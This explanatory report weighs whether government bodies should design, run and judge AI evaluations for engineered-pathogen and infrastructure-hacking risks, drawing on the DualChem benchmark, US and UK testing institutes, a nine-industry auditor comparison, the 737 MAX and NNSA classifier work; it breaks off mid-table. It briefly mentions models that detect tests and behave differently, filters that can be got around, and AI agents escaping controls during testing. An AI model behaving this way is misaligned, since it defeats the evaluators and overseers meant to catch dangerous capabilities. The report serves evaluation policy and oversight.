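# Should government bodies run and judge AI evaluations for engineered-pathogen and critical-infrastructure cyber risks?

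## What AI evaluations are and which public bodies run them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations test everyday qualities, such as whether a model gets its facts right or treats men and women alike. Others test whether a model could help cause harm on a large scale. This report covers two such harms, in which a model helps someone engineer a pathogen or break into the computer systems that keep power, water or hospitals running. Government institutes, private testing organisations and the companies that build AI models test for both. How far governments should take over running the tests and judging the results is an open question.

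The question of whether government should run the tests comes up for these two risks partly because of their size. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggests tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as a rough threshold for an "extreme" risk, and an engineered epidemic or a long power grid failure could plausibly reach it. The other reason is that publishing these tests could do harm, whereas anyone can safely publish a bias test along with its answers. A good test for pathogen risk has to concentrate on the steps at which most people would fail, so it amounts to a list of those steps. A cyber test may rely on a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

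The first argument for public bodies is that governments already hold some of the relevant knowledge under classification and have the cleared staff and secure buildings to handle it. Some developers at least partly agree. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in a post that Cybersecurity Dive quoted in May 2026 that companies cannot do national-security evaluations alone. The first argument against is that the same secrecy limits who can see a result, and therefore who can correct it. Much of the skill in testing AI models is also outside government.

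### From a threat model to a decision

DualChem, a chemistry test, shows how an evaluation runs from start to finish. The data company Scale AI released it in October 2026, having developed it with the US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Evaluations for pathogen and hacking risks go through the same stages.

An evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, and which step the AI would make easier. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a benchmark whose threat model involves a novice who asks realistic chemistry questions, with answers that could serve a good or bad purpose, instead of asking outright for a weapon. Earlier tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests, so they would miss this kind of user.

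The designers built the test from that threat model, using 600 questions that experts selected and PhD-level reviewers checked. Scale kept the questions private because models learn from widely circulated tests and then score above their actual ability. It then ran about 30 leading models on them. Models generally got about half the questions right, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. They often identified a question as potentially dangerous, and in most of those cases answered anyway. Scale's researchers had expected refusals to become more common as risk rose and benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

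Someone then has to interpret the 67 per cent score. If a harmful project needed ten such answers to be correct, a model with a 67 per cent chance on each, and with independent errors, would get all ten right about 2 per cent of the time. But a user who can spot a bad answer and ask again would do much better, and a handful of the 600 questions may matter more than all the rest. Interpreting the score requires knowledge of chemistry, of how such projects have failed in the past, and of what people with bad intentions are trying to do.

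The last stage is a decision about training, release or security. In the workflow Shevlane and colleagues describe, test results feed a risk assessment, which informs or binds that decision. A developer with a worrying result might delay a training run, train a weaker model, release the model only to some users, or not release it at all. Shevlane and colleagues also want testing to continue after release, because users find unforeseen uses and developers keep updating their models.

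Three steps of an evaluation need to be considered separately: *designing* the test, including the threat model behind it; *running* it to collect evidence; and *judging* what the evidence shows. Whether government should do the work can depend on the step. Designing requires knowledge of the hazard, and running requires engineers, computing power and access to the model. Judging probably depends most on independence from anyone who gains by a particular answer, and a government that wants its own AI industry to succeed against competitors does not automatically have that independence.

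DualChem already splits the work this way. The government chose chemistry as the subject, Scale contributed expertise in building tests, and CAISSI contributed knowledge of the risks. Scale then reported the scores. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government "has to be the one to make the analysis" and that Scale could build more such tests in any field the government cares about. Scale benefits from this division of labour because it sells testing infrastructure to public bodies. That doesn't justify rejecting the idea, but it does mean the idea needs better support than Fenkell's word.

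A mistake in an evaluation's design affects every later step. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber policy official, wrote of CAISSI's tests that capability assessments "are only as good as the threat models behind them", in a post that Cybersecurity Dive quoted. He wanted the centre to publish what it tests for. If a public body tests against the wrong attacker, it gets a wrong answer even when it runs the test flawlessly, and outsiders cannot notice the mistake unless they can see the threat model.

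### What testers can see and what they measure

Developers give testers different levels of access to a model. With *black-box access*, testers see only inputs and outputs, as a customer does. They might send in 600 chemistry questions and mark the replies. *Grey-box access* also lets them see some of what customers can't, such as intermediate reasoning that the commercial product hides. With *white-box access*, testers can examine the numerical activity inside the network while it produces an answer, perhaps to look for signs that the model has identified the question as a test.

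Shevlane and colleagues list the ability to tell testing from real use among the dangerous capabilities, because a model that has it can behave differently in the two settings. They also argue that nothing can replace a developer's own testing, since insiders know how the model works and have deeper access than outsiders normally get. A public body therefore normally starts with less access to the model than the developer has, however much it knows about pathogens or power grids.

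Refusals also complicate the measurement. Commercial models decline many dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show whether the model is capable of the task. A model that refuses to write attack code may write it very well once someone has found a way around the filter. Testers therefore ask for a *model without safeguards*, a version whose refusals and filters the developer has reduced or removed. Results from that version show roughly the most that a determined misuser could extract, while results from the version on sale show what an ordinary user can get. The difference between the two measures the effect of the safeguards.

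*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. FedScoop defines it slightly differently, as help beyond what the user already knows. If 5 in 100 novices could plan a laboratory procedure from memory, 30 with a search engine, and 45 with an AI model, the model would add 40 percentage points over memory but only 15 over the search engine. The 15-point gain is the one relevant to new risk. DualChem scores models' answers, not novices' work, so any conclusion about uplift from it is an inference.

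A *threshold* is a capability level that a developer or government has said must trigger some measure. For example, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, uses a classified threshold for cyber capability. A model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before the model's first release to selected partners (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

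### Developers, outside testers and public bodies

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models first, and have a commercial interest in the result.

Third-party evaluators are separate from both the developer and the government. METR, a non-profit in California, studies how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. SecureBio, also a non-profit, works on biological risks and helps write tests of what models know about virology. Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can attack computer systems. Their independence is limited because developers can restrict what these evaluators see or stop using them, as Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, points out.

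According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. A *publicly appointed evaluator*, by contrast, is an outside tester whom a public body chooses and pays. The two could have the same expertise, but only the auditor hired by a company risks losing that company's business.

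The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in 2025. It tests models itself, sometimes with its American counterpart. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. One part of the test, ExploitBench, measures how often the model can develop a complete working attack from a software vulnerability it is given. The two public bodies produced and published this assessment themselves, a much larger role than CAISSI had in DualChem.

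The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Unlike the British and American institutes, it has legal powers under the EU's AI Act to demand information from developers, evaluate models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf.

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, is increasingly involved in AI evaluations. Its director has a leading role in the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agency's Super Intelligence Security Center worked with CAISSI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA on guidance for developers whose AI agents escape their controls during training or testing.

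CAISSI is the American body that most resembles UK AISI. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after an executive order of 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The present name was in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The change probably follows from an order that Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) covers, under which federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". (CAISSI here means the same body at every date.)

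According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and to lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre is a small office, and by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research.

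CAISI can draw on other agencies' knowledge through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* dates the group to 20 November 2024. The founding members included the Defense Department with the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security with CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They lend experts and facilities, develop new tests and jointly assess risks in fields including biological security and critical infrastructure. If the US government knows things about these threats that private testers cannot, these agencies hold most of that knowledge, so CAISI's access to it depends heavily on how well the taskforce works.

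### The American testing agreements

CAISI gets models to test through agreements with AI companies. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 29 August 2024 and gave the centre access to major new models before and after public release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

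On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, the agreements allow joint research and government evaluation of models before and after public release. They also support testing in classified environments, and staff from other agencies may take part. Developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships continued under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

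NIST said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. It gave no breakdown by developer or type of risk, so the figure does not show how much of the work concerned pathogens or infrastructure, or how deep any single test went. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), a Reuters story carried by ARY News, reports that the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website within a week and that Reuters could not obtain an explanation.

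All of these agreements are voluntary, and in June 2026 Meta was the only major US developer that had not signed one. The administration was pressing it by email to sign, according to The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, and Meta said it hoped to do so soon. Earlier that month, the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models on national-security grounds. Companies subject to such orders may well find a request for voluntary testing hard to refuse, but that pressure comes from their wider dealings with the government, since the agreements give CAISI no power to require testing.

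## The case for public evaluators drawn from other high-risk industries

Governments have made different choices about who checks safety claims in other industries. Public inspectors judge the cybersecurity of American nuclear plants, while private auditors judge the safety of most radio devices. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine such arrangements to work out who should evaluate advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in evaluations that concern critical risks, need grey-box or white-box access, and involve sensitive information. Private firms could do most of the other work under public oversight.

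Robert Trager, one of Stein's co-authors, had earlier contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which argued that self-regulation by AI companies was unlikely to be enough and that outside experts should examine the most capable models. Stein and colleagues ask who those experts should be.

### How nine industries divide the work

Eight of the nine cases are American: aircraft certification, approval of radio devices, approval of medical software, audits of listed companies' accounts, ratings of financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for auditing large online platforms. The paper draws its cases from sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure and that also innovate quickly, because AI has both features. It uses "audit" to cover exploratory testing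 as well as inspection against fixed rules, and divides every audit into developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it. These are the same three steps as designing, running and judging an AI evaluation.

In nuclear cybersecurity, all parties help write the rules, public bodies and the plant's own staff collect the evidence together, and public bodies judge it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is heavily involved in all three steps when it certifies an aircraft. For radio devices, the government writes the rules and checks the auditors, but private auditors collect and judge the evidence because there are too many kinds of device for officials to test each one. Private auditors also handle most audits of company accounts, since many firms need one and an auditor can verify accounts without extensive trials.

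Stein and colleagues explain this pattern as a trade-off between independence and efficiency. A public body does not need the audited company's business, so it has less reason to be lenient. But it hires slowly and can't expand quickly when demand rises. A private auditor can expand and often has rarer skills, but it may want the client to hire it again. Stein and colleagues assume, without testing it, the economist Claude Ménard's idea that oversight works when the overseer's characteristics fit the industry's conditions.

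### The factors behind the choice

Four factors make up what the paper calls *criticality*, which raises the value of independence:

- *Risk uncertainty* is how poorly people understand the risks and how to measure them. The authors estimate it from the length of the relevant international technical standards and the share still in draft.
- *Harm to third parties* is how badly a failure could hurt people outside the company and its customers. For this they use the impact and likelihood figures in the British government's National Risk Register.
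- *Cost of verification* is how hard it is to establish that a company's claims are true. A desk check of the logic counts as cheap, and an experiment in real conditions counts as expensive.
- *Information sensitivity* is the harm that could follow if someone misused what the auditor has to see. The authors measure it by the strictest government rules on handling information about the product.

Three further factors affect what kind of auditor is practical. *Market concentration* matters because a public body can keep up with six companies more easily than with six thousand. Economists measure it by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. For AI, the paper assumes two firms with 25 per cent each and four with 12.5 per cent, which gives 2 × 625 + 4 × 156.25 = 1,875, well above its threshold of 1,000 for "high". *Skill specificity* is how rare the necessary expertise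 is, estimated from salaries. *Public salience* is how much the public cares about the risk, estimated from the number of Google News results. A public body can get funding and staff more easily for a risk that people worry about.

The paper then describes four kinds of auditor. Public bodies are the most independent, though political pressure or the hope of a later job in the industry can make them less so. Publicly appointed auditors bring specialist skills and don't depend on the audited company for their appointment, but tendering takes time, and some also sell consulting to the companies they audit. Auditors the company selects can start quickly but have an incentive to be lenient. Internal auditors know the product best and have the easiest access to it, but they share their employer's interest in releasing it.

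Three steps link these auditors to the factors. The first step is to determine how critical the audit is. If it is critical, the work should go to a public body or a publicly appointed auditor. A company may choose its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the procedure is standardised. The second step is to assess efficiency, which depends on how many audits there will be, what skills they need, and who has or could build those skills. The third step is to pick the kind of auditor whose strengths match the findings of the first two.

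### What the scores show

Stein and colleagues rate each factor low, medium or high, score these as 1, 2 or 3, and average the scores. For each industry, the table below gives their four criticality ratings, the average of all seven factors recomputed from the individual ratings, and the steps they classify as involving a public body.

| Industry | Risk uncertainty | Harm to third parties | Cost of verification | Information sensitivity | Average of all seven | Public body takes part in |
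|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.57 | all three steps |
| Aircraft certification | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.43 | all three steps |
| Medical software | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.29 | all three steps |
| Online platforms (EU) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | all three steps |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.86 | two steps |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.86 | designing |
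| Radio devices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.43 | designing |
| Company accounts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.43 | designing |
| Securities ratings | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.57 | designing |

Two of these averages differ from the printed ones because the paper's calculations for them leave out one of the seven factors. For nuclear cybersecurity, the paper gives 2.66, which is the average of four highs and two mediums, (4 × 3 + 2 × 2) ÷ 6 = 2.67, rounded down. The worked example elsewhere in the paper includes a third medium, which lowers the average to 18 ÷ 7 = 2.57. For securities ratings, the paper gives 1.5, and the seventh factor raises it to 1.57. Both corrections are small. The printed averages for aviation and telecoms, which here means radio devices, are correct. Aviation has three highs and four mediums, which average 2.43, and telecoms has one high, one medium and five lows, which average 10 ÷ 7 = 1.43.

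Advanced AI gets a range of scores because most of its ratings were uncertain. The low end has five mediums and two lows, or 12 ÷ 7 = 1.71. The high end has six highs and one medium, or 20 ÷ 7 = 2.86. The low score places AI among the industries where private auditors do most of the auditing, while the high score makes it more demanding than nuclear cybersecurity. This range is too wide to support a general conclusion that government should evaluate AI, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. It calls AI's criticality unclear and addresses its main recommendation to policymakers who agree with its reading of the risk.

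AI's range of scores is narrower for engineered-pathogen and critical-infrastructure cyber risks. Half of the range comes from harm to third parties and information sensitivity, the only two factors that run from low to high. If both are high, as seems reasonable for a test of whether AI can help engineer a pathogen, AI scores between 2.29 and 2.86. Every industry in the table that averages 2.29 or more has a public body in all three steps.

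The rating for information sensitivity may also be out of date. In 2024 the paper rated it low, or possibly high, because few rules then restricted sharing information about AI models. The American government has since set a classified threshold for cyber capability, which by the paper's measure would raise the rating for cyber tests at least.

The framework is somewhat circular. It requires an estimate of how much harm a model could cause before anyone has chosen the evaluator, but that harm is one of the things an evaluation is supposed to find out. Someone who expects AI to give novices little help with pathogens would rate the harm lower and end up with more private testing. The framework partly allows for this disagreement, because uncertainty about a risk itself counts towards public involvement, but it can't settle the disagreement.

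### Two biology tests, two answers

The logic is easier to judge on particular tests. Suppose that a developer has a new model without safeguards, and someone must find out whether it could help a novice through the difficult stages of engineering a pathogen. The testers have grey-box access. (The ratings that follow are illustrative, since the paper scores industries and not single tests.)

Harm to third parties is high. Uncertainty is also high, because good written advice may not lead to success in a laboratory. Verification is expensive because specialists have to probe the model by hand and interpret long answers. The information is sensitive because the questions and the model would be hazardous if stolen. All four criticality factors score 3, so under the first step, the evaluator should be independent.

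The second step also favors a public body. Few companies build such models, so a public body's slow hiring matters less than it would for radio devices. But the test needs both biologists and machine-learning engineers, and a government institute may not have enough of either. The third step therefore suggests a public body working with specialists it appoints. Stein and colleagues propose a joint team that would also include senior people from the developer.

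Two of the four ratings change if the evaluator instead tests the ordinary commercial version of the same model on multiple-choice virology questions that anyone can download with the answers. Verification cost falls to 1 because the test runs automatically, and information sensitivity falls to 1 because the test contains nothing secret. The harm and uncertainty ratings stay at 3 because they describe AI as an industry. The average of the four factors therefore drops from 3 to 2.

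That middling score would still justify some public oversight. But efficiency matters much more in the second step. Developers may want to run such a test on every update of every model, and an ordinary machine-learning engineer can do it. It therefore makes sense for a private evaluator or the developer to run the test, with a public body setting standards and checking a sample. A developer that exaggerated its result would also risk exposure, because any customer could repeat the test.

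Although both tests are about biology, the answers differ because of how hard the result is to check, how much of the material is secret, and how often someone has to run the test. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues apply the framework to the design of AI evaluations. They say much of the work of designing biological tests needs no security clearance, because a test can cover non-sensitive skills such as troubleshooting a laboratory method.

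Many real tests fall between these two examples. The chemistry test DualChem gives the tester only a model's answers, but its questions are private. The framework would leave it to the private market if access were the only criterion, but might not if sensitivity were. Stein and colleagues generally treat black-box tests as needing less sensitive information, yet their list of black-box methods includes adversarial tests that draw on expertise in chemical and biological threats. Their first recommendation covers grey-box and white-box tests, according to its text and the abstract, although its heading reads "Gray- and Black-Box", apparently by mistake. On that reading, a black-box test with hazardous questions meets only two of the three conditions for direct public involvement. It would make more sense to decide by the sensitivity of the material and treat the level of access as one part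 of that.

### How far nine cases can carry the argument

A rough check of the table's ratings suggests that sensitive information does not go together with public auditing, at least in these nine industries. The four with a public body in every step average 2.25 on information sensitivity, while the other five average 2.6. Medical software has the lowest rating, and a public body still takes part throughout.

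The paper's "high" rating for radio devices looks doubtful. The reason it gives mentions avionics and appears to be copied from the aviation entry, and the main text describes information about radio devices as less sensitive. But changing that rating to low only lowers the second average to 2.2, which leaves the two groups practically equal.

The groups differ much more in verification cost (2.5 against 1.4) and risk uncertainty (2.0 against 1.2). The comparison therefore supports public evaluators mainly where claims are expensive to check and the risk is poorly understood. Both conditions apply to the pathogen test above. The claim that secrecy in particular requires a public body needs other support.

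Power-grid cybersecurity is the hardest case for the secrecy argument. It has the highest possible rating for both harm and information sensitivity, yet outside auditors are heavily involved and the regulator mainly sets standards. A government can evidently let private individuals handle restricted information about critical infrastructure if it controls who they are. This approach may have limits, since Thurnherr and colleagues consider large-scale work with classified material difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas of national security. If they are right, secrecy would require a public body for a small group of tests and only vetting for the rest.

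The ratings are crude. The harm rating for medical software comes from a register entry about accidents with dangerous goods, which has little to do with software. That entry has limited impact and a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent, yet the rating is high. Online platforms are rated low on the basis of an entry for public disorder with the same impact and likelihood. Correcting the medical software rating to low would reduce its average from 2.29 to 2.00. The measure of public concern gives 43 million news results for cybersecurity at nuclear plants and 50,000 for the power grid, an 860-fold gap that probably reflects the search terms more than public opinion.

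Equal weighting is also a problem, because a high salary for auditors counts as much towards the average as a catastrophic risk to the public. The main comparison partly avoids this by leaving out salaries and news coverage and plotting only the criticality factors and market concentration. It still gives each of the remaining factors the same weight.

The deeper limitation is that the study records who performs audits but not whether the audits work. Nuclear regulators might do their own inspections because that is safer, or because of how the industry began. Audits can also fail for reasons unrelated to who performs them. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold algorithm developers accountable, and that the institutions around audits need careful design. Stein and colleagues did not cover what happens after an audit, such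 as publication and enforcement, to keep their paper short.

Stein and colleagues concede most of this. They describe their study as exploratory, with too few cases to quantify the differences between regimes, and they claim no causal link. They call the cut-offs between low, medium and high somewhat arbitrary, and they accept that politics and the location of existing skills also shaped these regimes. In effect, they reply that the cases illustrate a theory that has other support, including research on auditors' incentives such as a field experiment with auditors of polluting firms in India.

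That is a fair defence of the claim that an auditor's independence matters, but a weaker defence of public bodies in particular, because a publicly appointed auditor also has no need to please the company it audits. The four auditor types are also idealised, and a real institute may have less independence, skill or access than its type suggests.

### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Stein and colleagues also observe that public auditing can be an early stage. In aviation, medical devices and several other fields, public bodies learned from examining products over many years and wrote more standardised guidance, after which private auditors could take over some of the work. AI might follow the same path, with government institutes running difficult tests until the methods are routine. Aviation, which has the second-highest public involvement of the nine industries, also shows most clearly how handing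 over work can go wrong.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. One of the main causes was MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but Boeing had done part of the certification work. Good Morning America reported that the FAA delegates some of this work to manufacturers under a programme mandated by Congress. In the paper's terms, a public body was involved in all three steps, but internal auditors did some of the work.

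In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House transportation committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as a safety-critical system and had played down its novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny, according to Good Morning America. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft had complied with the rules but was still unsafe.

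This can be read as an argument for public auditing. The regulator let the manufacturer check its own product, and the manufacturer had a strong commercial reason to finish quickly. The Transportation Department's inspector general also traced the problem to delegation in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021). If FAA engineers had decided for themselves which systems were critical, they might have examined MCAS more closely.

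On the other reading, the case is a reason not to trust public bodies too readily. The FAA kept the final say and still approved the aircraft. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports the committee's finding that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts. DeFazio, who chaired the committee, and Larsen, who chaired its aviation subcommittee, later asked the inspector general to examine what they called the FAA's refusal to oversee Boeing properly. Among other things, they complained about a cockpit alert that did not work on more than 80 per cent of 737 MAX aircraft, a fault that Boeing had hidden from the FAA for over a year.

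Delegation also has serious defenders. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary reviewed the certification system in January 2020 and warned that radical changes could damage the collaboration and expertise behind decades of very safe flying, as reported in FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The House report came from the House committee's Democratic majority staff, and FAA administrator Stephen Dickson denied that the system was broken. The government has since tried to repair delegation without abolishing it. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations of a later expert panel, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to the agency's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

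The two crashes show that a public evaluator is most vulnerable when the company it oversees can influence what it examines, as Boeing influenced which parts of the aircraft the FAA looked at closely. An AI developer could have the same influence over a government institute if it decided which version of a model to submit and which new abilities to mention. The institute would also be tempted, as the FAA was, to rely on the developer, whose staff understand the model better than any outsider. The crashes cannot show whether full public certification would have been safer overall, since nobody knows what the FAA would have missed if its own staff had done all the work.

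The case therefore supports public control over an evaluation's scope more strongly than it supports having officials run every test. It also suggests that this control needs legal force. Boeing could not sell the 737 MAX to airlines without the FAA's certificate, and the agency still struggled to get the information it needed. CAISI has much less leverage than the FAA had, because the American agreements with AI developers are voluntary.

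## What is secret in these tests and who may see it

In the nine industries that Stein and colleagues compared, public auditors were no more common where the information was more sensitive. One reason may be that "sensitive" covers several different things. A test of whether a model could help someone engineer a pathogen can involve four kinds of secret:

- *Background secrets* are what the tester has to know before writing the test or marking it, such as intelligence on a weapons programme.
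- *Hazardous findings* are what the test turns up, such as a correct answer to a question that defeats most novices.
- *Company secrets* include unreleased models and models without safeguards.
- *Private test questions* lose their value if they reach a model's training data.

Background secrets are the only ones that a private tester may have no way to obtain. The tester produces the findings and often writes the questions, and the developer can show its model to anyone. The issue with the findings, questions and model is whether the tester can keep them secret.

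### Nuclear weapons data

An AI evaluation on nuclear weapons is the clearest case of a test that needs secret background information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design, manufacture and use of these weapons, whoever produced it. Most other American secrets must be classified by an official, who can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons data needs no such decision, so lawyers call it "born secret". A private evaluator who worked out a realistic answer key from scratch could break the law by sharing it.

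Secret information matters most for marking the answers. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from public information. They produced a credible design, but it took the laboratory's own experts to recognise that. Similarly, anyone can ask an AI model a question about nuclear weapons, but an evaluator may need the classified answer to tell a dangerous reply from a confident mistake.

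Anthropic gives this as its reason for seeking government help, since evaluating nuclear risks is hard "for a private company acting alone". In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after America's nuclear weapons. The agency's staff *red-teamed* the company's Claude models, meaning they tried to get the models to give dangerous answers. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. There, testers can ask classified questions without sending them to a company's ordinary servers.

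After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. The NNSA listed signs that separate talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it and turn it into the classifier.

The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts to test the classifier, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

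The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. The other 5.2 per cent passed as harmless, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. Overall, 96.2 per cent of the labels were right.

These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful, because a 5.2 per cent error rate on harmful prompts and no errors on harmless ones would average 3.8 per cent only at that share. In a set of 300, that leaves about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 50 would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of the 80 (0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20). The lack of false flags in the test is therefore weak evidence about real use, where harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones.

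In real use, the classifier raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reads several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, who did not know it was running.

These numbers measure how well the classifier works as a safeguard, not how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons. The case is useful here because the government kept the weapons data and released only a list of warning signs, and uncleared engineers could do the rest of the work. The same approach could work for a capability test if an agency can write questions that don't reveal the secrets behind them. That will be harder, since a good capability test focuses on the steps an agency would want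 to hide.

The law also doesn't require the people handling nuclear secrets to be government employees. Contractors run the main American weapons laboratories, and their staff work with restricted data every day. The NNSA now also processes such data in a cloud environment with Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. A company's employees can therefore carry out a realistic AI evaluation for nuclear risks if the government gives permission and provides the data.

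### Biology and infrastructure

Biology has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. American rules on the most dangerous pathogens control who may possess the organisms but mostly leave people free to write about them. Much of the hazardous knowledge is in published papers or is known to people who work at universities and biotechnology companies. A virologist without a security clearance can therefore write hard, realistic questions about laboratory work and recognise a good answer.

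Governments have a narrower range of exclusive knowledge about biology. It includes intelligence on who wants biological weapons, the unpublished history of past weapons programmes, and the results of classified defence research. This knowledge is most useful for the threat model, since it may show where in a project groups usually fail. But an official could often tell a private team which stage to concentrate on without sharing any of the intelligence.

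Knowledge of infrastructure weaknesses is more evenly split between government and industry. Power companies know their own networks, equipment makers know about flaws in their products, and security firms see attacks on their customers. The NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, know things about foreign hackers that companies don't. Intelligence agencies also keep some software flaws secret for their own operations. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits government testers with deep expertise in cybersecurity and other areas of national security.

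Private companies have information even about foreign hackers. In May 2023, Microsoft described Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into American infrastructure, the same day the US government and its allies published their own warning.

The legal restrictions vary just as much. The federal energy regulator can share restricted details of the power grid with outsiders who need them and sign a nondisclosure agreement. A vendor can likewise share details of an unfixed flaw in its own product. A flaw that the NSA keeps for its own use is classified, so a test built on it has to stay with the agency or with people it has cleared.

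Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), separates what the government shares with industry from what it keeps secret. Under one section, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA set up a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Under another, agencies develop the classified cyber benchmark, and the NSA's director decides which models pass its threshold.

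Keeping such secrets inside government does not guarantee safety. In 2017 someone leaked an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Within weeks the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world and badly disrupted British hospitals.

### Who was to do the classified testing

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) divided up the classified tests largely according to who held the background secrets. The AI Safety Institute, as NIST's testing centre was then called, was to lead voluntary unclassified testing for every major risk except nuclear. Other agencies were to add classified tests in their own fields.

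| Risk | Classified testing under the October 2024 memorandum | Public orders of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | NSA to build rapid, systematic tests within 120 days | NSA's director sets the classified threshold |
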